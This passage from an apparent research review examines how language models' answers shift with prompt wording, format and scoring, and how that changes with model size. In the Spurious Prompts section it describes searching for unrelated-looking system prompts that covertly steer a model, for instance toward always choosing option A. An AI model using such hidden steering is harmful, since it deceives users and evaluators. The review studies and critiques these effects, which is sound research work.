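| Gemma 3 4B | 32.31% | 36.25% | 3.9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.78% | 47.65% | 5.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 nano | 57.21% | 61.41% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 67.61% | 71.81% | 4.2 points |

The spread across formats fell with size in Qwen, rose in Gemma and stayed the same in GPT-5.2, even though the larger GPT-5.2 model was 10 points more accurate. Three pairs of models on one test can't establish a trend, but they show that the spread doesn't always shrink as models grow. The effect of format on which model scored higher also varied. The larger Gemma beat the smaller one in all 48 formats, whereas Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion one in seven of them.

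The same study suggests that some of this sensitivity comes from tokenization, which has little to do with understanding. Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A", which the model has to produce as its answer, never appears in the prompt. Models with such tokenizers often lost accuracy in the affected formats. Models in one series usually share a tokenizer, so adding parameters wouldn't remove the problem. Tokenization can't be the only cause, though, because Gemma 3's spread still grew with size even though its tokenizer always kept the letter separate.

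Average test scores also hide which questions the wording affects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* trained and tested four models from two families at two sizes, and separated each phrasing's overall effect from its effect on particular questions. The combination of phrasing and question accounted for 54% of the variability on average, and for more than 70% on some tasks. A phrasing that helps on one question can hurt on another, and hardly any phrasing is best or worst on every question. So even if we know that a phrasing lowers the average score by 3 points, we can't predict from that which answers it changes.

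### Searching for irrelevant prompts

Option labels and separators are part of the question, but Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, tested whether unrelated text can change how well a model performs. They searched for system prompts (the instructions a developer places before the user's question) that raise a model's score on a test without addressing the test's subject.

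Qwen3.5-27B first writes 24 candidate prompts. It is instructed to write about subjects such as rituals, sealed archives and lamp keepers, without referring to the subject of the test or using words such as "correct" or "verify". A filter then removes any candidate that contains a forbidden word. For arithmetic, the forbidden words include "number", "equation" and "calculate". The model under test answers a batch of training questions with each remaining candidate. The five best candidates go back to Qwen3.5-27B, which writes 24 variations on them, and this happens three times. Each round uses mostly new questions, plus some old ones, so that no prompt is chosen just because it suits one batch. Batorski and colleagues then select the best prompt on a second set of questions and report its accuracy on a third.

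The winning arithmetic prompt for Qwen3.5-27B casts the model as an archivist who burns each inquiry until one symbol survives the fire. Batorski and colleagues compared such winners with seven general-purpose prompts, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and with PromptWizard, a program that writes a relevant prompt for each test. They used seven tests of mathematics, medicine, science, general knowledge and reasoning about stories. Average accuracy was as follows:

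| Model | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt for each test | One irrelevant prompt for all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% | 34.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 73.3% |

The searched prompts did no better than the best general prompt on the two smallest models, but they beat it by 8.4 points on OLMo-3-7B and by 13.2 points on Qwen3.5-27B. There are good reasons not to take these results at face value. If we did, they would mean that irrelevant text has more influence on larger models, a stronger claim than that sensitivity survives scale.

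The comparison is uneven because each winning prompt was selected from as many as 96 candidates, while the seven general prompts involved no search. Using separate test questions guards against a prompt that won by luck. But the result is about the best prompt a search can find, and an arbitrary paragraph about lanterns might do nothing. PromptWizard is a fairer comparison because it also tailors its prompts to each test. Against it, the winning prompts' lead shrinks to 5.3 points in Qwen3.5-27B and disappears in OLMo-3-7B.

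Answer length is a bigger problem. The software cut every answer off at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, so longer answers lost their final line. Most of the general prompts encourage long answers, for example by asking the model to break the problem into parts or recall similar problems. Many of the winning prompts instead ask for brevity within a fictional framing. The archivist prompt, for example, tells the model to keep its words "minimal and heavy" and not describe the smoke. The best prompt for Qwen3.5-27B across all seven tests has hardly any fictional framing and tells the model to discard introductions, explanations and justification and return only the result.

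The gains mostly fit this explanation. Compared with the best general prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's test-specific prompts gained 18.4 points on MMLU-Pro, 13.3 on GPQA and 12 on MATH500, which all contain hard questions. They gained nothing on OpenBookQA, which has simpler science questions. With PromptWizard's prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored 83.1% on school arithmetic while the much smaller OLMo-3-7B scored 88.8%, which would be strange unless something was cutting the larger model's answers short. The murder mysteries in MuSR fit less well, because they require a lot of reasoning but the searched prompts brought no gain.

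Some of the winning prompts don't ask for brevity. OLMo-3-7B's prompt for the MATH500 competition problems casts the model as a baker and asks about the smell of yeast and the dust on an apron, which ought to make answers longer. This prompt scored 38.7%, against 29% for the best general prompt. This result is the best evidence of an odd effect, although the test has only about 100 problems. But OLMo's single prompt for all seven tests, which compares the model to a needle on a gauge and forbids description, scored 46.7% on the same problems.

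Batorski and colleagues compare prompt lengths but not answer lengths, so the explanation remains unproven. Raising the limit to several thousand tokens or adding "answer briefly" to the general prompts would test it.

The word "unrelated" is also too strong for many of these prompts. They avoid the subject of the questions but hint at the form of the task. For GPQA, where each question has four options, Qwen3.5-27B's winning prompt describes four tiles, only one of which fits the empty slot. Anyone expecting a multiple-choice question would see the connection. According to the instructions for writing arithmetic prompts, a prompt should "subtly induce a disciplined response style".

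Batorski and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of the winning prompts and of descriptions of the tests. They found that the winning prompts were about as far from the descriptions as random text is. This rules out the possibility that the prompts were covertly about mathematics or medicine, but the comparison could easily miss a shared structure, such as one right choice among four.

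The hints in the prompts are plainest where the goal was to make a model always choose the first option. Batorski and colleagues told Qwen3.5-27B to write prompts that would lead a model to do this without telling it to. One of these prompts includes the words "the first one is the only presence felt". With prompts of this kind, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% when the prompt ordered it to pick the first answer. The three smaller models chose A on 64% to 70%. When they restricted the search to gibberish, Qwen3.5-27B's rate fell to 56.7%.

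The meaning of the words therefore explains much of the effect, and the largest model followed the hint best. This is closer to semantic responsiveness than to spurious prompt sensitivity, provided that a model should follow hints in its system prompt. The result supports the view that larger models respond more to meaning at least as well as it supports the view that sensitivity to wording and format survives scale.

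Qwen3.5-27B was about as accurate on GPQA with gibberish prompts (55.2%) as with readable ones (54.4%). However, the gibberish contained scraps of plain English, such as "No extra text" and "Do not write more", which are requests for a short answer.

Other attempts at steering probably had no effect. Prompts meant to produce prime numbers got them in 14% to 15% of arithmetic answers from every model, large or small. That looks like the usual share of primes, though Batorski and colleagues give no figure for an unsteered model. When told directly to produce primes, Qwen3.5-27B did so 65.7% of the time.

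The prompts also transferred badly between tests. OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% on school arithmetic with the prompt found for that test, but 14.2% on the same test with the prompt found for medical exams. Batorski and colleagues conclude that the effects depend on the model and test. Part of the drop may come from the answer format, since the multiple-choice prompts they print ask for the letter of an option, while arithmetic needs a number.

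*Spurious Prompts* shows that developers can't judge a system prompt's effects by its apparent subject. But it is only weak evidence that truly irrelevant text matters more as models grow, because the gains may come from brevity and the strongest steering may come from hints.

### Preferences that tuning adds

Instruction tuning lowered sensitivity to format in most of the models that Qin and colleagues tested, but it can also teach new preferences for surface features. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) followed four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters through the stages of tuning. At each stage they gave the models a passage and a question, and recorded whether the answer matched the passage. In two of the three datasets the passages contradicted the facts, so a model that answered from memory would get the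 question wrong.

They then tested how well a surface feature, such as the length of a passage, separated right answers from wrong ones. They measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen passage from the right answers scores higher on the feature than a randomly chosen one from the wrong answers. A chance of 0.5 means the feature does not separate the two.

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate sample answers. During this stage, all four models became more likely to use short, fluent passages that shared words with the question, but their use of passages didn't improve overall. In the model that Wangsajaya and colleagues tracked step by step, accuracy on the two contradictory datasets stayed between about 80% and 90% throughout.

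The next stage, preference tuning, trains a model to favor one of two answers over the other. In Llama-3.2-1B, it brought the preferences back to about where they had been before tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, it strengthened the preference for shared words. The preferred examples in the larger model's training data had more word overlap than the rejected ones, by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a gap of 0.008 in the smaller model's data. The larger model ended up with the stronger preference, but its training data is a likelier reason than its size.

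These preferences aren't necessarily spurious. A passage that shares words with the question is often the relevant one, and a short, fluent passage may be easier to use. Wangsajaya and colleagues compared different passages rather than rewriting one passage in two styles, so they didn't separate the effect of wording from that of content. The change over time is more informative, because the passages stayed the same while the models' use of them shifted. A difference in sensitivity between a small model and a large one may therefore come from tuning data that the developer never published.

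*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* suggests why tuning on many phrasings of each instruction leaves some sensitivity. During training, each phrasing pushes the model's parameters up or down. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings of the same instruction pushed in opposite directions, and averaging the pushes cancelled about a fifth of their total size. When training changed all of a model's parameters, two methods that resolve these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variance between phrasings, with little loss of accuracy. If that holds for larger models, sensitivity persists at scale partly because developers haven't trained against it.

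### Frontier and reasoning models in 2026

Most of the models above are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently, over repeated tries and across a family.

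Much of that drop would occur even if wording had no effect. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, gets four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The consistency score also mixes repeats of a question with variants of it, and "closely related" is a looser standard than "same meaning". So the score can't show how many failures come from wording.

The exam also overstates how often the best models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, frontier models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release. The exam does establish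 that a model can be right 97% of the time on easy questions and still be hard to rely on for any one of them.

Tests that isolate wording in recent models have had mixed results. In Yang and colleagues' medical tests, paraphrasing one sentence changed some of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's answers, though run-to-run variation probably accounts for part of that. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports the opposite for questions about values. People gave the same answer to different paraphrases about 85% of the time, and eight of the nine models did so 100% of the time. Consistency under paraphrase didn't always extend to other changes. Reversing the order of the options in a survey question about interest in politics moved the share choosing one answer by about 4 percentage points among people, less than 1 point for the OpenAI and Qwen models, and almost 11 points for Mistral's.

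The strongest evidence against the view comes from Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (here, play money) and a sure amount between 5 and 15. From 50 answers at each amount, they estimated the sure amount a model treats as equal to the gamble. They then varied the order of the options, the answer format and the wording, with 37 versions that restate the same information and 31 that add a true or irrelevant sentence.

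Mikaelson and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with extended reasoning switched off. The larger versions were steadier than the smaller ones in every generation, and newer generations were mostly steadier than older ones, so the improvement didn't depend on extended reasoning. They also tested four frontier models with their usual reasoning settings. For three of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, the estimated amount moved by less than 0.01 tokens across the rewordings and not at all when the options swapped places.

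This result is striking, but two details of the test make the models look steadier than they are. The figures for rewording leave out the most variable fifth of the versions, which is where the effect of a bad wording would show up. The problem can also be solved with a simple calculation. A model that multiplies the payoff of 20 by its probability of one half gets 10, so it will take any sure amount above 10, however the question is worded. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they do this calculation more often. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions that can't be settled by calculation, such as which of two job applicants to interview.

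Claude Opus 5 was the exception. Its estimated amount moved by 0.86 tokens across the rewordings, 0.95 when the options swapped places, and 1.46 when it saw all eleven choices together instead of one at a time. (Mikaelson and colleagues call it the most stable of the four models, but their figures show it was the least stable.) Its estimate also varied between repeats of the same prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.31. If each reworded version's estimate is that noisy, chance alone would produce a range of about 0.8 tokens across the middle four-fifths of the versions, so the wording would explain almost none of the movement. The effects of order and presentation are harder to attribute to chance. Opus 5 is as recent as the three models that barely moved, yet predicting its estimate would still require knowing how the choices were laid out.

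## The case that scoring methods and chance inflate the measured sensitivity

A scoring rule that recognizes only certain forms of answer can give a model a different score when rewording the prompt changes the form of its answer but not the content. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity reported in the literature arises this way. Chance variation between runs also inflates the measured sensitivity. If both effects are large, the dispute over how scale affects sensitivity is partly about measurement. A small model could look more sensitive than a large one because it is worse at sticking to an answer format.

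### A correct answer in the wrong form

NarrativeQA is a set of questions about books and film scripts. A common way to score it compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Precision *P* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and the score is

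F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

In an example from Hua and colleagues, the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". Only "years" matches, so *P* and *R* are both one half and the score is 0.5. The wrong answer "60 years" would also score 0.5, and the correct answer "It had been fifty years" would score 0.29. If one prompt leads a model to write numerals and another leads it to write words, its score on this question halves although its answer hasn't changed.

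Log-likelihood scoring, which is common on multiple-choice tests, counts whichever option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, without using any written reply. One of the templates that Hua and colleagues used asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that obeys will begin with "I". If the software compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at that point, it is comparing four letters the model wasn't about to write, and their ranking may be a poor guide to the option it would have named a few words later.

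### Twelve templates scored two ways

Hua and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of their six tests were multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond) and three asked for written answers (NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA). They put each question into 12 templates. On the multiple-choice tests, the templates differed in the instruction, the option labels and the requested reply format. The researchers scored the answers by the usual rules where a test had any. They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and had it judge whether the two answers matched.

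Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so under some templates the log-likelihoods probably carried almost no information about the model's answer. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Every other open model except Qwen2 also varied much less on this test with the judge.

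The models' rankings also became more consistent across templates. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every template and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Test | Log-likelihood, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
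| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last column makes the judge look better than it is, probably because the commercial models are well ahead of the open ones and so are easy to rank. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the order of the four open models still depended a good deal on the template.

Crude rules, rather than rule-based scoring in general, inflate the measured sensitivity. On MATH, software that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent found about as little variation as the judge did.

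The results for two older models matter most to the argument about scale. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching to the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. If the judge was right, the older method had missed at least a third of the model's correct answers. For Mistral-7B, the standard deviation fell from 3.9 points to 1.0. These small models from 2023 were therefore already fairly steady on average, which leaves less improvement to attribute to scale.

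Hua and colleagues also had three students mark one model's answers to a sample of 50 questions per test, under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong, which they take as evidence that templates hardly matter. But on the other 27%, correctness varied with the template, and on GPQA alone it varied on 48% of the questions. People marked these answers, so rigid matching can't explain the changes.

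Counting a question as sensitive if any of 12 templates changes the result exaggerates the effect of a single rewording. On ARC-Challenge, the result changed under at least one template for 14% of questions, but the students' marks imply that two templates picked at random would give different results on only about 4%. The claim that templates hardly matter fits ARC-Challenge much better than it fits GPQA.

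### Judges also respond to wording

A model used as a judge may itself be inconsistent. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge saw each item with two wordings of the instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and saw each wording twice. The researchers measured how much less often a judge gave the same verdict across the two wordings than across identical repeats.

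Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The drop was 5.7 points for the factuality of statements, 4.5 for which of two responses people preferred, and 3.4 for which of two passages was more relevant. Much of the drop for coherence comes from the five-point scale, since merging the ratings into "high" and "low" reduced it to 7.4 points. After allowing for the fact that models from one company tend to share weaknesses, only the drops for coherence and factuality clearly exceeded the 2 points that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider meaningful in practice.

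Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found larger effects with five judges and five wordings of each instruction. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.89 when judges saw identical prompts and 0.40 across wordings. People given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. In a smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that switching to an equivalent judging prompt reversed the preferred response in 5 of 20 cases.

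These findings weaken Hua and colleagues' results less than they might seem to. Their study used the same judging prompt for all 12 templates in a test, so rewording that prompt would mostly have raised or lowered all 12 scores together. Unlike the judges in *JudgeSense*, their judge also had a reference answer to compare with. Its verdicts closely matched the students' (a kappa of 0.92), though the match was weakest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67.

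The choice of judge still mattered in one case. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini did. Subasic and colleagues also found wide differences between judges that rated correctness from 1 to 5 against a reference answer. Agreement across wordings ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. A judge can be a good remedy for rigid scoring, but researchers have to check each judge on the task at hand.

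### Stable accuracy can hide changed answers

Like the spread, the standard deviation of accuracy misses changes that cancel out. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where prompts with similar overall accuracy produce different answers to the same questions. They tested 16 models on sets of factual questions, including the medical test Med-HALT, for which they shuffled the answer options into 20 different orders.

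Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 34.8% on Med-HALT, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, but it changed its answer on 60.5% of the questions in at least one of the orders. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, but changed its answer on 31.0%.

Larger models didn't reliably change fewer answers. In the Pythia series, the share of changed answers on Med-HALT fell from 49.8% at 2.8 billion parameters to 37.6% at 6.9 billion, then rose to 50.1% at 12 billion. In the OPT series, the share on TruthfulQA, where the order of the worked examples varied, rose with each increase in size, from 15.4% to 23.4%.

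Ganesh and colleagues chose each model's answer by the probabilities it gave the options, so the objection to log-likelihood scoring also applies here. The models are also old, and most did little better than guessing on Med-HALT, where even a small influence can change an answer. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to recent models. But the students who marked answers for Hua and colleagues found a milder form of the same pattern, so scoring doesn't fully explain it.

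### Subtracting chance from a comparison of sizes

Better scoring doesn't remove variation caused by chance. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that fixing the prompt and the software that reads the answers corrects systematic errors but leaves the variation between runs. That variation can be large. When Subasic and colleagues repeated identical judging prompts at a temperature of 0.7, agreement was 0.39, about as low as it was across different wordings at a temperature near zero.

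*JudgeSense* shows how chance can distort a comparison of model sizes. The three figures in each cell are for Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

| Task | Same verdict under two wordings | Same verdict on identical prompts | Cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 85.2%, 88.8%, 95.2% | 91.2%, 93.0%, 99.6% | 6.0, 4.2, 4.4 points |
| Coherence | 56.0%, 57.6%, 70.4% | 72.8%, 78.0%, 97.6% | 16.8, 20.4, 27.2 points |
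| Relevance | 87.0%, 93.2%, 95.2% | 90.8%, 96.0%, 99.2% | 3.2, 0.4, 3.6 points |
| Preference | 76.9%, 86.9%, 95.4% | 82.7%, 91.2%, 99.6% | 6.5, 5.0, 2.7 points |

(The last column isn't always the exact difference between the other two, because it uses only one order of the candidates in the relevance and preference tasks.)

After subtracting the variation that occurs even when the prompt is unchanged, the effect of rewording falls steadily with model size only on preference, and it rises on coherence. The second column alone makes larger models look less sensitive to wording on every task because it includes that variation, which also shrinks with size.

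The subtraction can understate the sensitivity to wording of a judge that often contradicts itself, because such a judge has less agreement left to lose. For that reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, which excludes the smallest model's figures for coherence and preference and the middle model's for coherence. The smallest model also gave unreadable replies on 11% of the preference prompts, while the largest gave none, so part of the gap in the second column may come from scoring. The results undercut the apparent improvement with size, but they don't establish that size makes no difference.

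### A five-day test of 14 models

In 2026, participants in ARENA, a training program for AI safety research, spent five days testing whether rewording prompts affects larger models less when the prompts test conduct rather than knowledge. They measured honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They also expected deeper changes, such as a new tone or framing, to matter more than typing errors and formatting.

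GPT-4o mini wrote 26 variations of each base prompt. Each of 14 models answered each base prompt 20 times and each variation 4 times. The models had a wide range of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure of general capability, so the study compared models by capability, not parameter count. Other models judged the answers, giving yes-or-no verdicts on honesty and persuasion and a score from 0 to 1 for sycophancy.

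Contrary to both predictions, the participants found no clear relation between a model's capability and how much rewording affected it, and deeper changes didn't have consistently larger effects. But in almost all the models, the variations shifted sycophancy scores more than repeating the original prompt did. Most models showed the same pattern on honesty and persuasion, but less clearly. The direction of the shifts varied across models and tests.

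The one exception was presenting the situation as hypothetical, which consistently raised sycophancy, but less so in more capable models. However, this relation with capability rests largely on a few weak Llama models. Testing 26 variations on three tests also gives 78 possible relations with capability, and about four would appear significant at the usual 5% level even if none were real.

The study could easily have missed a real relation. It used two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion, so each variation got eight verdicts per model. If a model behaved badly half the time, the difference between a variation and the original would have a standard error of about 19 percentage points, and only a shift of nearly 40 points would be distinguishable from chance. Many models also scored close to 0 or 1 on the original prompts, so their scores had little room to move in one direction.

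More repeats would have fixed only part of this. With *N* base prompts and *K* runs of each, the variance of an average effect is roughly

(*D* + *R*/*K*) / *N*,

where *D* is how much the true effect differs between prompts and *R* is the variance between runs. Raising *K* shrinks only the second term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the same two sources of error in test scores. On a set of 99 programming problems, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that unlimited repeats would narrow the uncertainty about new problems by only 14% for the median model. With two or three prompts per test, the ARENA results say very little about how models respond to rewording in general. They are about equally compatible with a moderate benefit from capability and with none.

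### A paraphrase check on 262 decisions

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses far more prompts. It studies urgent choices in which a person or animal is in little danger but an object is about to be damaged. In one, a healthy dog is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model has to say which it would deal with first.

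To check that their results didn't depend on wording, they had one model rewrite all 285 prompts and two others reject any rewrite that altered the meaning, read unnaturally or barely changed the text. This left 262 rewrites. Four models then answered each rewrite four times, as they had the originals. The table shows how often the models chose the person or animal.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change (95% interval) |
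|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 points (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 points (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 points (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 points (−22.3 to +9.8) |

Every interval includes zero, so the check detected no reliable shift. The intervals for DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi make an average shift of more than 10 points unlikely, but the interval for Jev is too wide to rule out much. Individual choices could also have changed without moving the averages. For every model except Jev, different models labeled the answers to the originals and the answers to the paraphrases, and this difference in labeling could have hidden a small shift or created one.

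The models did respond when the facts changed. In a separate set of ten prompts where the person or animal was in greater danger than the object, these four models chose to help the person or animal 95% to 100% of the time. This is some evidence of semantic responsiveness without a large average effect of wording, though Li and colleagues didn't compare model sizes and don't claim that their result covers every kind of rewording.

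### The claims about scale after these corrections

This argument most weakens claims that a new format moves accuracy by tens of points. For example, the 76-point gap in FormatSpread shouldn't count as a change in what the model would tell a user until someone has rescored the answers by their meaning. The lower sensitivity scores that Qin and colleagues found in larger models need a similar check, because those scores are based on the probability of an option's letter.

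The claim that larger models give steadier answers still holds, but much of the improvement in the Qwen3 judges was a drop in run-to-run noise. Mikaelson and colleagues' repeated tests with gambles are less affected by chance and remain the best evidence that larger versions of recent models are steadier, at least on problems that a simple calculation can solve.

The claim that sensitivity survives scale holds better for individual answers than for averages, and it depends on how the prompt is changed. In *Brittlebench*, the worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points in all six open models, but by 5.7 points in GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Typing errors and other changes to individual words lowered accuracy more, by up to 9.3 points in Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, 7.5 points with 32 billion, and 6.5 points in Claude Opus 4.5. Chance inflates these figures somewhat because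 each is for the worst variant in its group, measured in a single run. They still suggest that larger models are modestly less sensitive, but that the problem remains.

Which sensible template a test used therefore matters less when forecasting a model's average score, provided the scoring recognizes correct answers in any form. Forecasting a single answer to a hard question still requires the exact prompt, and one earlier run of that prompt may not be enough.

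## The case that scale strengthens both the filtering and the copying of context

A fourth view is that scale strengthens two processes, filtering and copying. Filtering means discounting context that conflicts with what a model learned in training, and copying means favoring a word because it has just appeared. If this view is right, a larger model will be better at ignoring a false statement but worse at ignoring a stray word. The earlier arguments instead treat a model's sensitivity to its prompt as one quantity, which shrinks with scale, persists, or comes partly from the scoring.

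### Four kinds of context

The main evidence concerns contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favor a word because it has just appeared in the context, even if the word has nothing to do with the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named the effect. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, then measured how it changes with size. They had models continue sentences such as "The capital of Germany is", and put one of four kinds of context first:

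- Related: a true statement about a similar case, such as "The capital of France is Paris."
- Irrelevant: a true statement on another subject, such as "Dolphins are mammals."
- Random: a single arbitrary word, such as "Telescope."
- Counterfactual: a false answer to the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich."

Each context contains a distractor, a wrong answer that the model might copy. Here the distractors are "Paris", "mammals", "Telescope" and "Munich".

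Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. When one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, the model treats it as about 2.7 times as likely, and each further point multiplies that ratio by 2.7 again. Entrainment is the change in a token's logit when the context is added:

Δ(*t*) = logit(*t* with context) − logit(*t* without context).

In the smallest model, for example, the average logit of a random word rose from −1.70 to −0.87 once the word had appeared, a shift of 0.82 before rounding.

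### Two trends with opposite signs

Kukreja and colleagues tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, on more than four million pairings of a context with a question. They fitted a power law to the results,

*E*(*N*) = *aN*^*b*,

where *E* is the average shift in the distractor's logit, *N* is the number of parameters, and *a* and *b* are constants. A negative *b* means that the shift shrinks as models grow, and a positive *b* means that it grows.

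The largest model has about 117 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the law predicts that the shift changes by a factor of 117^*b*. For false statements, the law predicts a 4.8-fold fall (117^(−0.330) is about 0.21), and the measured shift fell 4.2-fold, from 9.69 to 2.30. For random words, it predicts a 2.8-fold rise, and the measured shift rose 2.4-fold, from 0.82 to 1.97.

| Context | Exponent *b* (95% interval) | Shift at 111M | Shift at 13B | Predicted change | Measured change |
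|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −0.330 (−0.44 to −0.22) | 9.69 | 2.30 | ÷4.8 | ÷4.2 |
| Related | −0.135 (−0.16 to −0.11) | 7.06 | 3.90 | ÷1.9 | ÷1.8 |
| Irrelevant | +0.091 (+0.05 to +0.13) | 3.02 | 4.61 | ×1.5 | ×1.5 |
| Random | +0.217 (+0.14 to +0.30) | 0.82 | 1.97 | ×2.8 | ×2.4 |

The exponents had the same signs in six models from Pythia, a separately trained family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They were −0.258 for counterfactual contexts (−0.27 to −0.24), −0.089 for related ones (−0.14 to −0.03), +0.078 for irrelevant ones (+0.05 to +0.11) and +0.156 for random words (+0.09 to +0.22). No interval in either family includes zero, so the difference in sign is unlikely to be a chance result of one training run.

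Whether the trends continue is less clear. In Cerebras-GPT, much of the change came between 590 million and 2.7 billion parameters, where the shift for false statements fell from 6.50 to 2.46 and the shift for random words rose from 0.87 to 1.76. After that, both nearly levelled off. Pythia's figures kept changing up to 12 billion parameters, so the levelling off may be peculiar to Cerebras-GPT. Even so, these curves are a weak basis for predictions about models many times larger.

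### Copying heads and a presumed filter

Kukreja and colleagues explain the split as the result of two competing processes. Larger models get better at picking up patterns from the prompt, as they do with flipped labels, and also at detecting when the prompt contradicts their prior knowledge. A false statement about Germany triggers both processes, and the filtering outweighs the copying. The word "telescope" contradicts nothing, so only the copying shows. The researchers measured only the models' outputs, and the two processes are their interpretation.

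Niu and colleagues found direct evidence of the copying in the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. They gave each of the 1,024 heads an on-off switch and trained the switches to lower the distractor's logit relative to the right answer's, while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, turning off 36 heads was enough. On average, the distractor ranked 1,757th among possible next tokens without any context and 38th with it. With the context present and those 36 heads off, it fell back to 1,290th. Turning them off hardly harmed the model's other abilities.

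These heads differ from the better-known induction heads, which predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the context. Entrainment doesn't require a repeated cue like A, since even a single random word becomes more likely after it has appeared.

Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each kind of fact, which would suggest many narrow mechanisms. Zheng and Shi (2026) revise that conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They searched for heads on 19 kinds of relation separately, then on all of them together. Of the 80 heads from the joint search, 75 also appeared in at least one separate search. Switching off the joint set restored the right answer's lead slightly better on average than switching off each relation's own set. Switching off heads that rarely appeared in the separate searches had almost no effect.

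A shared copying mechanism could strengthen with scale, but Zheng and Shi worked with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and didn't compare sizes. None of this work locates a filter, either. A simpler explanation for the trend with false statements is that larger models have learned the facts better. In Cerebras-GPT, the right answer's average logit without context rose with model size from 4.62 to 8.29 on those questions, and a model that favors Berlin more strongly may not need a separate process to avoid answering Munich.

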